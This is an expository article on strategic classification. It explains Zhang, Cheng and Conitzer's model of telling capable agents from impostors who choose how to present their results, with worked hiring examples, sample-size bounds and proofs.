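# Telling capable agents from impostors when agents choose how their results are shown

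## The evaluation problem and the terms it needs

Evaluators often judge people and firms on evidence that those people and firms prepared. A university reads the papers a candidate chose to write up, an investor sees the projects a start-up chose to pursue, and a college scout watches the clips a high-school coach chose to send. Economists and computer scientists treat this as a classification problem with conflicting interests. The evaluator wants to accept capable candidates and reject the others, but every candidate wants to be accepted, and the candidates control how their results appear. The questions are whether any evaluation rule can tell the two groups apart and how many results it would need.

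*Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) gave these questions a general mathematical form. It calls the evaluator the principal and the candidate the agent, as economists do, and introduces the model with a hiring decision.

### One hiring decision

A university wants to hire a strong researcher in applied machine learning. Its committee doesn't read candidates' papers and only counts how many they have at three conferences. Researchers have three kinds of ideas: purely theoretical, purely applied, and mixed. COLT accepts any idea with theoretical content, KDD accepts any idea with applied content, and NeurIPS accepts all three kinds. Each idea can become only one paper.

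The committee wants a researcher half of whose ideas are of both theoretical and applied interest, with 40% of only applied interest and 10% of only theoretical interest. Half the ideas of a strong theorist who wants the same job are also of both kinds of interest, but 40% are only theoretical and 10% only applied.

If the committee hires on the number of NeurIPS papers, both candidates will send everything there, and their records will look alike however many years the committee waits. If it counts KDD papers instead, the applied researcher can publish 90% of her ideas there and the theorist at most 60%, so a cut-off of, say, 75% will separate them in the long run. The theorist is a good researcher and counts as an impostor only because this committee wants an applied one.

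The order of moves is as follows:

1. The principal announces a policy, meaning a rule for which records lead to acceptance, and commits to it.
2. The agent, who knows the policy and the agent's own quality, obtains a result in private.
3. The agent turns that result into something the principal can see, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The principal looks only at what the agent sent, and accepts or rejects.

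The principal's commitment to its announced rule is a substantive assumption. *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, a companion paper by Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), contrasts its set-up with Bayesian persuasion, a family of models in which the party with the information commits in advance to how it will reveal it. Here the agent commits to nothing and does whatever works best against the announced rule.

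### Types, samples, signals and errors

A *type* is the agent's underlying quality, which the model represents as a probability distribution over results. The capable type, which the principal wants, draws its results from a distribution g, and the impostor type draws from b. The principal knows both distributions but does not know which one the agent draws from. Each private result is a *sample*, and the samples are independent. A *signal* is what the agent produces from a sample. In the hiring example, the ideas are samples and the papers are signals.

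A list of permitted conversions specifies which signals each sample can become. The agent converts every sample into exactly one signal and may choose any that the list allows. After T rounds the principal holds T signals, and the policy maps them to a decision, possibly with some randomness.

The principal can make a *false acceptance* by accepting an impostor or a *false rejection* by rejecting a capable agent. Zhang and colleagues assume that the principal wants to minimize the larger of the two error probabilities. Other aims are reasonable too. In the companion paper, the principal may put a value on accepting each kind of candidate, or set targets such as accepting at least 90% of good candidates and at most 10% of bad ones.

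The model represents missing work with an "empty" signal, which an agent sends in any round where it shows nothing. It also includes an "empty" sample, for a researcher who had no worthwhile idea that year, and an agent with an empty sample can only send the empty signal. A principal who sees a gap in the record therefore cannot tell whether the agent had nothing to show or hid what it had.

### What the agent is free to do

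The agent's two main moves in the model are hiding a sample and converting it, and neither directly lowers the agent's payoff. Hiding is conversion to the empty signal. Some models allow only hiding. In *When to Request Evidence?* (2026), for example, an agent who has seen a test result can report it or stay silent, but cannot report a different one.

Paying for another sample is a separate move, which the 2019 model excludes by fixing the number of rounds. In *When to Request Evidence?* each test costs the agent money and also has a cost for the principal, so whether to test is part of the strategy. In the literature on strategic classification, people pay to change the features that a classifier uses. According to *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024), the large majority of that literature studies such changes. The paper itself studies candidates who decide whether applying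 is worth the price of a qualifying test.

Forging means sending a signal that none of the agent's samples could have produced. The core model assumes that agents cannot forge. It needs this assumption because, if any agent could send any signal, an impostor could copy the capable type's record exactly and no policy would separate them. The assumption is safest where something outside the model enforces it, such as the digital signatures on individual samples that the companion paper mentions. It is much less safe when, for example, the signal is an image that the agent has had time to edit.

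Agents might also respond to a test by getting better. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, analyse a principal who screens an agent with several tests. They find that stringent tests in a fixed sequence are optimal when the agent only misrepresents his type, while less stringent tests given all at once are optimal when he really improves. In the 2019 model the agent's type never changes, so all the effort he puts into the record goes into appearance.

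### Why the policy must anticipate reshaping

Suppose samples come in three grades, with these frequencies:

| Type | Strong | Middling | Weak | Strong-looking, if middling work can pass as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Impostor | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A principal who saw raw samples could accept an agent if at least half of them look strong. Over a long record, the capable type's share of strong work settles near 0.6 and the impostor's near 0.4, so this rule accepts the capable type and rejects the impostor.

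If agents can present middling work as strong, the capable type gains 0.2 and the impostor gains 0.5. Both then pass the threshold, the impostor by more. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would make things worse, because only the impostor would pass.

A cleverer rule based on the share of strong-looking work does not help either. The capable type can show any share from 0.6 to 0.8 by choosing how much middling work to make look strong, but the impostor can match any of these shares, because it can show anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

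That leaves the weak work, which the capable type produces twice as often. If agents cannot pass off good work as bad, a policy that accepts them only when at least 15% of their work is weak would separate the two types in the long run. If agents can spoil good results on purpose, that policy fails as well. So whether a good policy exists depends as much on the list of conversions as on the raw frequencies.

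### How far apart two honest sources are

To assess how much reshaping harms the principal, we need to measure how different two types are when no agent reshapes its results. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, which Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of outcomes.

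Suppose there are only two outcomes, strong and not strong. The capable type produces them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the impostor with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The total variation distance is the largest gap, which is 0.2 on "strong". Half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.2 + 0.2)/2, is also 0.2.

The differences for all three grades are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.3. The set "strong or weak" has the largest gap, with probability 0.8 for the capable type and 0.5 for the impostor. So on honest samples, the principal would do better to count middling work than strong work.

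Canonne proves that for any test based on a single sample, the probabilities of false acceptance and false rejection add up to at least one minus the distance. In the two-outcome example, this lower bound is 0.8. Accepting whenever the sample is strong meets the bound exactly, with a probability of 0.4 for each type of error, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

Canonne also records the data processing inequality, by which applying the same processing to both sources cannot increase the distance between them. The inequality does not carry over directly to strategic agents, because each type chooses its own processing, the capable type to stand out and the impostor to blend in. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a *directed* total variation distance, which measures how far one type can keep its signals from the other type's best imitation.

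### How many honest samples it takes

One sample is weak evidence of an agent's type, so the principal collects more. Suppose the capable type produces some kind of result more often than the impostor by a margin of ε. Over T samples, the observed share of such results typically differs from its true value by 1/√T, up to a constant factor. The principal can detect the gap only once this error is smaller than ε, so T must be on the order of 1/ε². *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives the same reason for coins. A fair coin and a slightly biased one both produce many heads and tails, and it takes about 1/ε² flips to overcome the variance.

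A precise guarantee is not hard to get. Put the cut-off halfway between the two expected shares. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, then limits each kind of error to at most exp(−Tε²/2). To push both errors below δ it is enough to have

T ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/ε².

With permitted errors of 5%, 150 samples are enough at a margin of 0.2, 600 at 0.1, and about 60,000 at 0.01. In the three-grade example, 67 samples are enough for a principal who counts middling work (margin 0.3), compared with 150 for one who counts strong work (margin 0.2). The calculation is rather cautious, so fewer samples may be enough. The permitted error δ affects these numbers much less than the margin does, because it enters only through a logarithm.

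No test avoids the 1/ε² growth in every case. Zhang and colleagues show this with a coin that lands heads half the time for the impostor and slightly more often for the capable type. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) already treats the coin result as well known. In *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, Kazemi and Jog (2026) state the same rule in terms of n, with the smallest bias detectable in n flips being about 1/√n.

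There is an exception when one source never produces a certain outcome and another produces it with probability ε, a case Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) consider in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*. A single occurrence then identifies the second source, and about 1/ε samples are enough to expect one. If the capable type solves one in a hundred problems of a kind that the impostor never solves, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, whereas the general formula calls for about 60,000 attempts.

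Both cases follow from a finer measure, the Hellinger divergence, which is one minus the sum over outcomes of √(g·b). Pensia and colleagues note that when the principal cares about both errors equally, the number of samples needed is proportional to ln(1/δ) divided by this divergence. The divergence is about ε²/2 for a fair coin against one with bias ε, and about ε/2 when one type never produces an outcome that the other produces with probability ε. So 1/ε² is the right planning figure when both types produce a mixture of good and bad results, but it is far too high when the capable agent can achieve something the impostor never can.

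### Where the model came from, and what evidence can test it

The 2019 model draws on three older lines of work. The economics of signalling, which goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), contributes the idea that applicants choose what employers see, though Spence's signals are costly and the model's are free. The list of permitted conversions has a precedent in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), where Green and Laffont let the messages available to an agent depend on the agent's true characteristic. They asked when the revelation principle still holds, that is, when a principal loses nothing by considering only policies under which agents tell the truth. In *Implementation with partial verification* (2001), Singh and Wittman suggested that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive, and studied schemes that do not rely on truth-telling.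 Zhang and colleagues point out that partial verification corresponds to a special case of their model, with a single sample that the agent's type fully determines. The third line of work is distribution testing, the branch of computer science that Canonne surveys, which studies how many samples a decision needs. Because the 2019 model allows repeated draws, it can address how many samples the principal needs to tell agents apart, as well as whether the principal can do so at all. More recent work has reintroduced costs. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), for example, a regulator offers a menu of tests at different costs and learns something from the agent's choice.

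Different kinds of evidence address different questions. Proofs establish what any policy can or cannot achieve, given a list of conversions and an agent who responds to the policy as well as possible. They do not establish whether real agents respond that well. Researchers can also take real records, such as credit files, and simulate agents who withhold parts of them. These simulations measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on realistic data, but the withholding follows a rule that the researchers wrote. Experiments with people replace that rule with actual choices, and the experimenter knows everyone's true quality, but the stakes are small and the tasks are artificial. Only the records of evaluation systems in use can show how much reshaping occurs when careers or money depend on the result. In those records, neither the researcher nor the principal can usually see the true type,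 so it is hard to tell how many of the accepted agents were impostors.

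## What theory proves about one capable type and one impostor

In the hiring example, a committee can tell the applied researcher from the theorist by counting KDD papers but not by counting NeurIPS papers. Zhang and colleagues prove a general rule for when a useful count exists. The rule depends only on the two distributions and the list of permitted conversions. These also determine, up to a constant factor, how long a record the principal needs.

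### The model in symbols

Let S be the set of possible samples and Σ the set of possible signals. The permitted conversions form a graph with samples on one side, signals on the other, and an edge from a sample to a signal whenever an agent with that sample can send that signal. For instance, a mixed idea has edges to all three conferences. The empty sample has a single edge, to the empty signal. If agents can hide work, every other sample also has an edge to the empty signal.

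A *reporting strategy* gives, for each sample, the probability of sending each signal that the graph allows. Suppose the applied researcher sends her applied ideas to KDD and her theoretical ideas to NeurIPS, and tosses a coin between KDD and COLT for each mixed idea. If her ideas are 40% applied, 50% mixed and 10% theoretical, her papers will be 65% KDD, 25% COLT and 10% NeurIPS. A strategy turns a distribution over samples into a distribution over signals, and the principal sees only draws from the second. The probabilities in a non-adaptive strategy are the same in every round, while those in an adaptive strategy can depend on the signals sent so far.

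### Which signals to count

Suppose the principal picks a set A of signals and counts how many of the agent's signals fall in it. The *preimage* of A, written pre(A), contains every sample that an agent could turn into a signal in A. The preimage of KDD, for instance, consists of applied and mixed ideas. An agent can produce a counted signal from every sample in the preimage and from no others. So the highest long-run share of counted signals the capable type can reach is g(pre(A)), the probability that g gives to the preimage. For the impostor it is b(pre(A)).

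A is a *separating set* with margin ε if g(pre(A)) exceeds b(pre(A)) by ε. The table below applies this definition to the applied researcher we want and four rivals. The last three columns show the highest share of rounds in which each candidate can produce a paper of the kind being counted.

| Candidate | Theoretical | Applied | Mixed | No idea | COLT papers | KDD papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
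| Wanted applied researcher | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Theorist | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Less productive applied researcher | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Less versatile applied researcher | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Researcher with only mixed ideas | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four candidates come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last is an extra case. All the rates are invented, and Zhang and colleagues note that they use real conference names only for amusement.

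Counting NeurIPS papers is the same as counting all papers, because NeurIPS takes every kind of idea. The same is true of counting papers at any two venues together, because at least one of the two takes each kind of idea. The three counts in the table therefore cover every set of venues the committee could choose.

Against the theorist, only the count of KDD papers works, with a margin of 0.3. Against the less productive researcher, the committee should count all papers, which gives a margin of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for KDD papers alone. This is the case that needs the empty sample, because this rival's weakness is having no worthwhile idea in 30% of rounds.

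The less versatile researcher and the wanted researcher can each fill 90% of their records with KDD papers, so the KDD count doesn't distinguish them. The COLT count separates them by a margin of 0.1, so the committee should count papers at the theory conference even though it wants an applied researcher. The wanted researcher's only advantage is that more of her ideas are mixed, and COLT accepts mixed ideas but rejects purely applied ones. The problem is harder when the committee must also rule out the theorist, because the wanted researcher cannot send the same mixed idea to both KDD and COLT.

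### How closely an impostor can imitate

A separating set describes the problem from the principal's side. The directed total variation distance describes it from the agents' side, as a game in two moves. The capable type first chooses a strategy, which produces some distribution α over signals. The impostor, knowing α, then chooses a strategy whose distribution β is as close to α as possible. The distance from g to b is the gap that remains when both play as well as they can:

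d(g, b) = max over α of (min over β of the total variation distance between α and β).

The order of moves favours the impostor, who knows exactly what he has to copy. The principal can sensibly assume this order as a precaution, because an impostor who has studied successful candidates will know how they present their work.

Calculating the distance directly would mean searching infinitely many strategies for both types. Zhang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the distance equals the largest margin of any set of signals. In the hiring example, this leaves three numbers to compare.

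The proof has two halves. The first shows that the total variation distance is at least the largest margin. Let A be the set with the largest margin. The capable type can turn every sample in the preimage of A into a signal in A, so that a share g(pre(A)) of its signals lies there. Whatever the impostor does, at most a share b(pre(A)) of his signals lies there. The total variation distance between two distributions is at least their difference on any one set, so here it is at least the margin of A.

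The second half shows that the distance cannot be larger either:

1. Let α be the capable type's best choice and β the impostor's closest imitation. Let A be the set of signals that the capable type sends at least as often as the impostor.
2. Suppose the impostor has some samples that he could turn into signals in A, but turns into another signal instead. He must already be sending that other signal too often, since it lies outside A.
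3. If he moved a little of this excess to a signal in A that he sends too rarely, his imitation would improve. That is impossible, because β is already the closest.
4. The signal in A might instead be one that both types send equally often, in which case a small move leaves the distance unchanged but takes that signal out of A. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by choosing, among equally close imitations, one that makes A as small as possible.
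5. So the impostor already puts everything he can into A, and his share there is exactly b(pre(A)). The capable type's share is at most g(pre(A)). The distance is the difference between the two shares, so it is at most the margin of A.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a generalization of Hall's marriage theorem, which concerns pairing the members of two groups when only some pairs are compatible. In Hall's theorem, everyone in the first group can have a partner unless some subgroup of them has too few compatible partners. Similarly, the impostor can copy a distribution of signals exactly unless he has too few suitable samples for some set of signals.

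For the applied researcher and the theorist, the directed distance is 0.3. Their honest distance, which applies when the committee reads every idea itself, is also 0.3 (half the sum of 0.3, 0.3 and 0). By this measure, the committee loses nothing by counting KDD papers instead of reading. This result depends on having a venue that excludes theoretical work. If NeurIPS were the only conference, the honest distance would still be 0.3, but the directed distance would be 0.

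### Why the direction matters

Ordinary distances are the same in both directions, but this one need not be. The researcher with only mixed ideas can send any idea to any venue, so he can copy whatever record the applied researcher produces. The table confirms that no count favours her, and the distance from her to him is 0. (It cannot be negative, because the principal can always choose the empty set, whose margin is 0.)

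In the other direction the distance is 0.4. He can publish every idea at COLT, but she can publish at most 60% of hers there. A university that wants him can therefore keep her out, but it cannot keep him out if it wants her. Most universities would not mind this, since he is if anything the more versatile of the two. The asymmetry does harm when the principal wants to avoid the more flexible agent. The honest distance between these two researchers is 0.5, the largest in the table for any pair that includes the wanted researcher, so the raw difference between two types is a poor guide to whether a principal can separate them.

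The directed distance still satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. On the set where the margin between x and z is largest, that margin is the sum of the margins between x and y and between y and z, and neither can exceed the corresponding distance. Therefore, if y can copy x perfectly and z can copy y perfectly, then z can copy x perfectly.

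### At distance zero, no record is long enough

Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if the distance from g to b is positive, some policy accepts the capable type and rejects the impostor with probability approaching 1 as the record grows. If the distance is zero, the impostor is at least as likely to be accepted as the capable type under every policy and for every length of record.

Zero distance means that the impostor can match any distribution of signals the capable type can produce. If the capable type uses the same strategy in every round, the impostor can use the matching strategy in every round. Because the samples are independent, the two records then have the same distribution, however long they are.

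The capable type can't distinguish herself from the impostor by adapting to earlier signals, for example by switching to COLT after three KDD papers. After any sequence of signals, she uses some strategy for the next round, and the impostor can match that strategy too. If their records have the same distribution up to some round, matching her next step keeps them the same for one more round. By induction, their complete records have the same distribution.

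So the impostor can be at least as likely to be accepted as the capable type, and sometimes more likely. Suppose the committee required 95% of papers to be at KDD. The researcher with only mixed ideas could always meet this target, while the applied researcher would usually fall short on a long record.

The argument applies to any form of policy, including policies that depend on the order of the papers, reward particular combinations or decide partly at random. If the impostor's chance of acceptance is at least as high as the capable type's, the probabilities of false acceptance and false rejection add up to at least 1, so the larger of them is at least one half. The principal could do at least as well on that larger error by ignoring the record and tossing a fair coin.

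### At a positive distance, counting is enough

When the distance is positive, Proposition 1 guarantees a separating set A with margin ε equal to the distance. Under the policy in Theorem 3 of the same paper, the principal accepts the agent if the share of signals in A is at least g(pre(A)) − ε/2, halfway between the two types' best long-run shares. For KDD papers, the cut-off is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75.

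If the capable agent turns every sample in the preimage of A into a signal in A, her count equals the number of her samples that fall in the preimage. This number is a sum of independent draws, with an expected share of g(pre(A)). The principal rejects her only if the actual share falls more than ε/2 below the expected share, which by Hoeffding's inequality has probability at most exp(−Tε²/2).

The impostor gains nothing by adapting his strategy to the record so far. He can score in a round only if his sample falls in the preimage, and his earlier signals do not affect his next sample. His count is therefore at most the number of his samples in the preimage. For the principal to accept him, that number must exceed its expected value by at least Tε/2, so the same bound applies. Both errors are below δ once T reaches 2 ln(1/δ)/ε². This is the formula for honest samples, with the strategic margin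 in place of the honest one.

The agents' freedom to reshape their results affects the length of the record only by making ε smaller. The policy depends on neither T nor δ, so the principal can keep the same cut-off as the record grows. Doubling the length of the record squares the bound on each error, and letting T grow without limit proves the positive half of Theorem 1. The guarantee needs only a fixed strategy from the capable type and holds even if the impostor adapts.

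In the published reviews of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, one referee found it surprising that a principal who could use much more complex policies needs only to divide signals into good and bad and count the good ones. Another, less impressed, noted that the sample bound follows almost immediately from Hoeffding's inequality and assumes that the principal already has a separating set. Both comments are fair. The main theoretical step is Proposition 1, which guarantees that a separating set exists, though finding it can be computationally hard.

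The guarantee also requires the capable agent to know the policy and respond to it as well as possible. An applied researcher who sends a quarter of her eligible ideas to NeurIPS will have a long-run KDD share of 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If the record is long enough, the policy will almost certainly reject her. To pass in the long run, she must send more than five-sixths of her eligible ideas to KDD. A real committee with this rule would therefore reject some capable researchers who had never studied it.

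### How many samples are really necessary

With permitted errors of 5%, the formula gives 67 papers for telling a capable candidate from the theorist and 600 for telling one from the less versatile researcher. With 67 papers, the committee would accept a candidate if at least 51 were KDD papers.

These numbers are sufficient but higher than necessary. An exact binomial calculation shows that 24 papers are enough to tell the applied researcher from the theorist if the committee requires at least 19 of the papers to be at KDD. The committee would then wrongly reject the applied researcher about 3% of the time and wrongly accept the theorist about 4% of the time. At three papers a year, that takes eight years. The less versatile researcher can fill half his record with COLT papers, and the more versatile one can fill 60% of hers. Telling them apart takes about 265 papers by a normal approximation,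 or 88 years at the same rate.

So separation in the limit can be of very little practical use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a record is too short to be decisive, a principal might do better with an outcome between acceptance and rejection. For example, a university could offer a fixed-term post.

Zhang and colleagues' coin lands heads with probability ½ for the impostor and ½ + ε for the capable type. Under any policy, the number of flips needed to tell the two apart reliably grows with 1/ε². The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and adds up over independent samples. By the bounds in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), one flip contributes at most 4ε² when ε is small, so T flips contribute at most 4Tε². By Pinsker's inequality, twice the square of the difference between the two types' acceptance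 probabilities is at most the divergence, so the difference is at most ε√(2T).

If a principal accepts the capable type with probability 0.95 and the impostor with probability 0.05, the two probabilities differ by 0.9. This requires T to be at least about 0.4/ε², or 41 samples at a margin of 0.1. That is far below 600, but both bounds grow with 1/ε². The dependence on the permitted error δ is also right for this pair, because *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) shows that on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² flips are necessary and sufficient.

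The wording of Theorem 3 suggests that the lower bound applies to every pair of types at distance ε, but the proof covers only the coin. The wider claim fails when one type never produces some outcome. For example, the wanted researcher never has an idle round, while the less productive researcher has one 30% of the time. A committee that rejected anyone with an idle round would never reject the wanted researcher, and after nine rounds it would accept the less productive one with probability 0.7⁹, about 4%, whereas the general formula gives 67 rounds.

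Rules of this kind are fast but fragile, because they depend on a probability of exactly zero. If the wanted researcher had an idle round just 2% of the time, the committee that rejects any gap would turn her away about 17% of the time over nine rounds. A rule that tolerates a few gaps would be safer but would need a longer record.

### The three grades again

In the earlier example, the capable type produces strong, middling and weak work with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the impostor does so with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The table shows how each freedom reduces the distance in this example. The last column uses the general formula with errors of 5%.

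| What agents can do with their work | Best signals to count | Capable type's share | Impostor's share | Margin | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only show it as it is | Strong and weak | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 67 |
| Show it as weaker than it is | Strong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 150 |
| Pass middling work off as strong | Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 600 |
| Do both | None | – | – | 0 | No number is enough |

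When agents can do both, counting weak work no longer helps. Only strong and middling work can pass as strong or middling, and the impostor has more of the two combined (0.9 against 0.8), so no set of signals favours the capable type.

Suppose the capable type shows all its work unaltered. The impostor can then imitate it perfectly by changing only how he presents his middling work. He presents 40% of it as strong, 20% as weak and the rest as it is. His signals are then 60% strong, 20% middling and 20% weak, the same as the capable type's. He has to make some middling work look worse than it is because a record with too little weak work would reveal that he is an impostor.

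Neither freedom alone would have eliminated the margin. An evaluator could restore a margin of 0.1 by making it impossible to spoil work on purpose, or a margin of 0.2 by checking that strong-looking work is strong. If the two take about the same effort, checking strong-looking work is the better choice, since it requires a record of 150 samples rather than 600.

### What the proofs assume

The theory assumes that the principal knows both distributions, which is more than the counting policy requires. To set a cut-off, the principal needs only a lower limit on the capable type's share in one set and an upper limit on the impostor's. Suppose a committee knew only that the researchers it wants can place at least 85% of their ideas at KDD, and that theorists can place at most 65%. It would have a margin of 0.2, and 150 papers would be enough. Knowing the distributions matters more for choosing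 the set.

The principal also has to know which conversions are possible, and mistakes here can be much more harmful. If KDD began accepting theoretical papers without announcing it, the theorist could publish all his ideas there. This one new edge in the graph would reduce the distance from 0.3 to 0, and a committee that still counted KDD papers would accept him every time. A referee of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked where the graph would come from in a natural application, and raised the paper's score after they replied with further examples. Later work treats the graph as something to learn. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) studies a principal who must use a sample of agents to find a good set of outcomes to accept. In one version, each sampled agent reveals all the moves open to it. In a harder version, the principal observes only where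 the agent went and whether it was qualified.

The samples in the hiring example may not be independent, because one research project often leads to several similar papers. If ideas came in batches of five of the same kind, the five papers in a batch would carry no more information than one. At a margin of 0.3, the general formula would then require 67 batches, or 335 papers. A principal who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident.

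The theory also assumes that agents cannot forge signals and that their types never change. If agents could forge signals, every distance would be 0. Fixed types rule out a theorist who responds to the KDD rule by learning to do applied work, which a university might welcome. Zhang and colleagues list costly signals and agents who invest in improving their type as directions for further research, and in the 2022 paper on gaming and improvement, agents can do either.

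The model also requires every agent to take part. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) relaxes this requirement in a setting like drug approval, where an agent with private beliefs about a product decides both whether to take part and what to report. The principal sets a threshold on the p-value, a measure of how surprising the submitted data would be if the product did not work. Moving the threshold changes who applies as well as who passes, so the principal has to predict who will apply before it can calculate its error rates.

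## What theory proves about many types and about ordered signals

A real committee usually has to turn away several kinds of candidate at once. Counting the signals in one separating set is enough against one impostor type, but the same set may not expose another. Zhang and colleagues prove that the principal can still succeed if it could separate each capable type from each impostor type when those were the only two. The principal needs a longer record, however, and capable agents may have to change how they report along the way. Much of this burden disappears if agents can change their results in one direction only, as when a musician can crop a recording but cannot restore what she cut.

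### Two rivals who call for different venues

The university wants to hire an applied researcher who can place up to 90% of her ideas at KDD and up to 60% at COLT. The theorist can place only up to 60% at KDD but can beat her at COLT. A less versatile applied researcher can match her at KDD but can place only up to 50% at COLT. Neither the KDD count nor the COLT count therefore excludes both rivals.

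Whatever fixed mixture of venues she picks, either the theorist or the less versatile researcher can produce the same record. The theorist can copy any mixture with at most 60% of the papers at KDD, and the less versatile researcher can copy any mixture with at most 50% at COLT. For neither to be able to copy her, she would need more than 60% of her papers at KDD and more than 50% at COLT, which adds up to more than 100%.

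Zhang and colleagues suggest that she get around this by sending more than 60% of her ideas to KDD in odd-numbered years and more than 50% to COLT in even-numbered years. In the long run, the theorist cannot match her share in the odd years, and the less versatile researcher cannot match it in the even years. This counts as adaptive reporting in the model because her strategy varies between rounds, although it depends only on the year and not on what she has already published. A capable agent never needs to adapt against a single impostor type, but she may need to against two.

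### A policy in phases

Theorem 4 generalizes the alternation to a policy for k capable types and ℓ impostor types, where the directed distance from every capable type to every impostor type is at least ε.

1. The principal divides the record into ℓ equal phases, one for each impostor type, and announces the timetable.
2. In each phase it runs k counting tests, which compare each capable type with that phase's impostor.
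3. It accepts an agent who has passed the tests for at least one capable type in every phase.

Each phase is aimed at one impostor, and a capable agent passes by concentrating in each phase on the signals that impostor cannot match. An impostor may do well in the other phases but will probably fail every test in the phase aimed at him.

The policy uses kℓ tests. If each errs with probability at most δ/(kℓ), the probability that any of them errs is at most δ. Putting δ/(kℓ) into the two-type formula gives the length of one phase, and multiplying by ℓ gives the length of the record:

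T ≥ 2ℓ ln(kℓ/δ)/ε².

Extra capable types are cheap, because k appears only inside the logarithm. Extra impostor types are expensive, because each one adds a phase.

With one capable type, two impostors, permitted errors of 5% and a smallest margin of 0.1, each phase takes 738 papers and the whole record takes 1,476. The margin against the theorist is 0.3, so 82 papers are enough for his phase, and a committee that sizes each phase to its own margin needs 820 papers instead of 1,476. The formula is still cautious. A normal approximation suggests that slightly more than 300 papers would be enough, which would take about a century at three papers a year.

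One phase can sometimes screen out several impostors. Suppose the committee also wants to exclude the less productive applied researcher, who can produce a KDD paper in at most 70% of rounds. A KDD phase with a cut-off of 80% screens out both him and the theorist, so the committee still needs only two phases for three impostors.

The capable agent has to know the timetable. Suppose a good researcher who has never heard of it sends applied ideas to KDD and theoretical ideas to COLT, and tosses a coin for each mixed idea. In every phase, about 65% of her papers will be at KDD and 35% at COLT. The cut-offs are 75% and 55%, so over a long record she will fail both tests.

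### Why the right signals can be hard to find

With three venues, the committee can check all eight sets by hand, but sixty venues form more than a billion billion sets. Theorem 2 shows that deciding whether any set of venues separates two types is NP-hard in general. A fast method that worked in every case would also solve many well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

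The proof starts from one member of that family, Set Cover. Given a list of topics and a list of journals that each cover some of them, can a reader cover every topic with a certain number of journals? Zhang and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into an evaluation problem. With four topics, four journals and a limit of two, their recipe gives these two types:

- The capable type has 12.5% of its ideas in each of the four topics, and can publish each of these only in a journal that covers its topic. The other half of its ideas fit only a catch-all outlet.
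- The impostor can publish all its ideas in the catch-all outlet. It can also publish 37.5% of them in any journal it likes, and for each journal it has a further 4.2% that fit that journal and no other.

The impostor can put its whole record in the catch-all outlet, so the principal must count only papers in some selection of the journals. If the selection misses a topic, the capable type can reach at most 37.5%, and the impostor can always exceed that. If the selection covers all four topics, the capable type reaches 50%, while the impostor reaches 45.8% when the selection has two journals and 50% when it has three. So a separating set exists only if two journals can cover all four topics.

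The principal has to cover everything the capable type does with as few signals as possible, since each extra signal gives the impostor another one to use. Trying every pair is easy with four journals, but with 60 journals and a limit of 30, there are about 10¹⁷ possible sets of 30.

More data would not remove this difficulty. In the cases the proof constructs, the margin shrinks only moderately as the puzzle grows, so a principal who knew the right set could confirm it with two sums and a record of manageable length. NP-hardness also describes the worst case. For a committee with a dozen venues, a computer can try all 4,096 sets in an instant.

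### Results that change in only one direction

Many evaluations have more structure than the journals in that proof. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a band that asks applicants for video recordings. An applicant who films a whole performance can crop it to show only her best playing, but nobody can recover the full performance from the cropped video. Withholding works the same way, since an agent can turn a result into no result but not the reverse.

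The formal version has four conditions:

- Samples and signals are the same things.
- Agents may always show a sample as it is.
- An agent who can turn s into t, and t into u, can also turn s into u.
- No series of changes leads back to where it started.

Mathematicians call such an arrangement a *partial order*. It is partial because some pairs are unrelated. For example, an agent cannot turn a crop from the first half of a performance into a crop from the second half, or vice versa.

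Agents who can only make their work look better, by passing weak work off as middling and middling work as strong, also satisfy the conditions.

In a review that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one referee calls the motivation for this special case weak and asks more generally which lists of conversions make the problem manageable. The question is reasonable, but cropping and hiding are probably among the most common things people do to their records, so the special case covers much of what happens in practice.

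### When truth-telling costs the principal nothing

In an ordered setting, telling the truth means showing every sample unaltered. The *revelation principle* is the claim that the principal loses nothing by considering only truthful policies. The usual argument for it is that the principal can do the reshaping on the agent's behalf. A band that judges applicants on their best five minutes could ask for complete recordings and pick out the best five minutes itself. Applicants would then gain nothing by cropping, because the band can take any excerpt from the complete recording that it could take from a crop.

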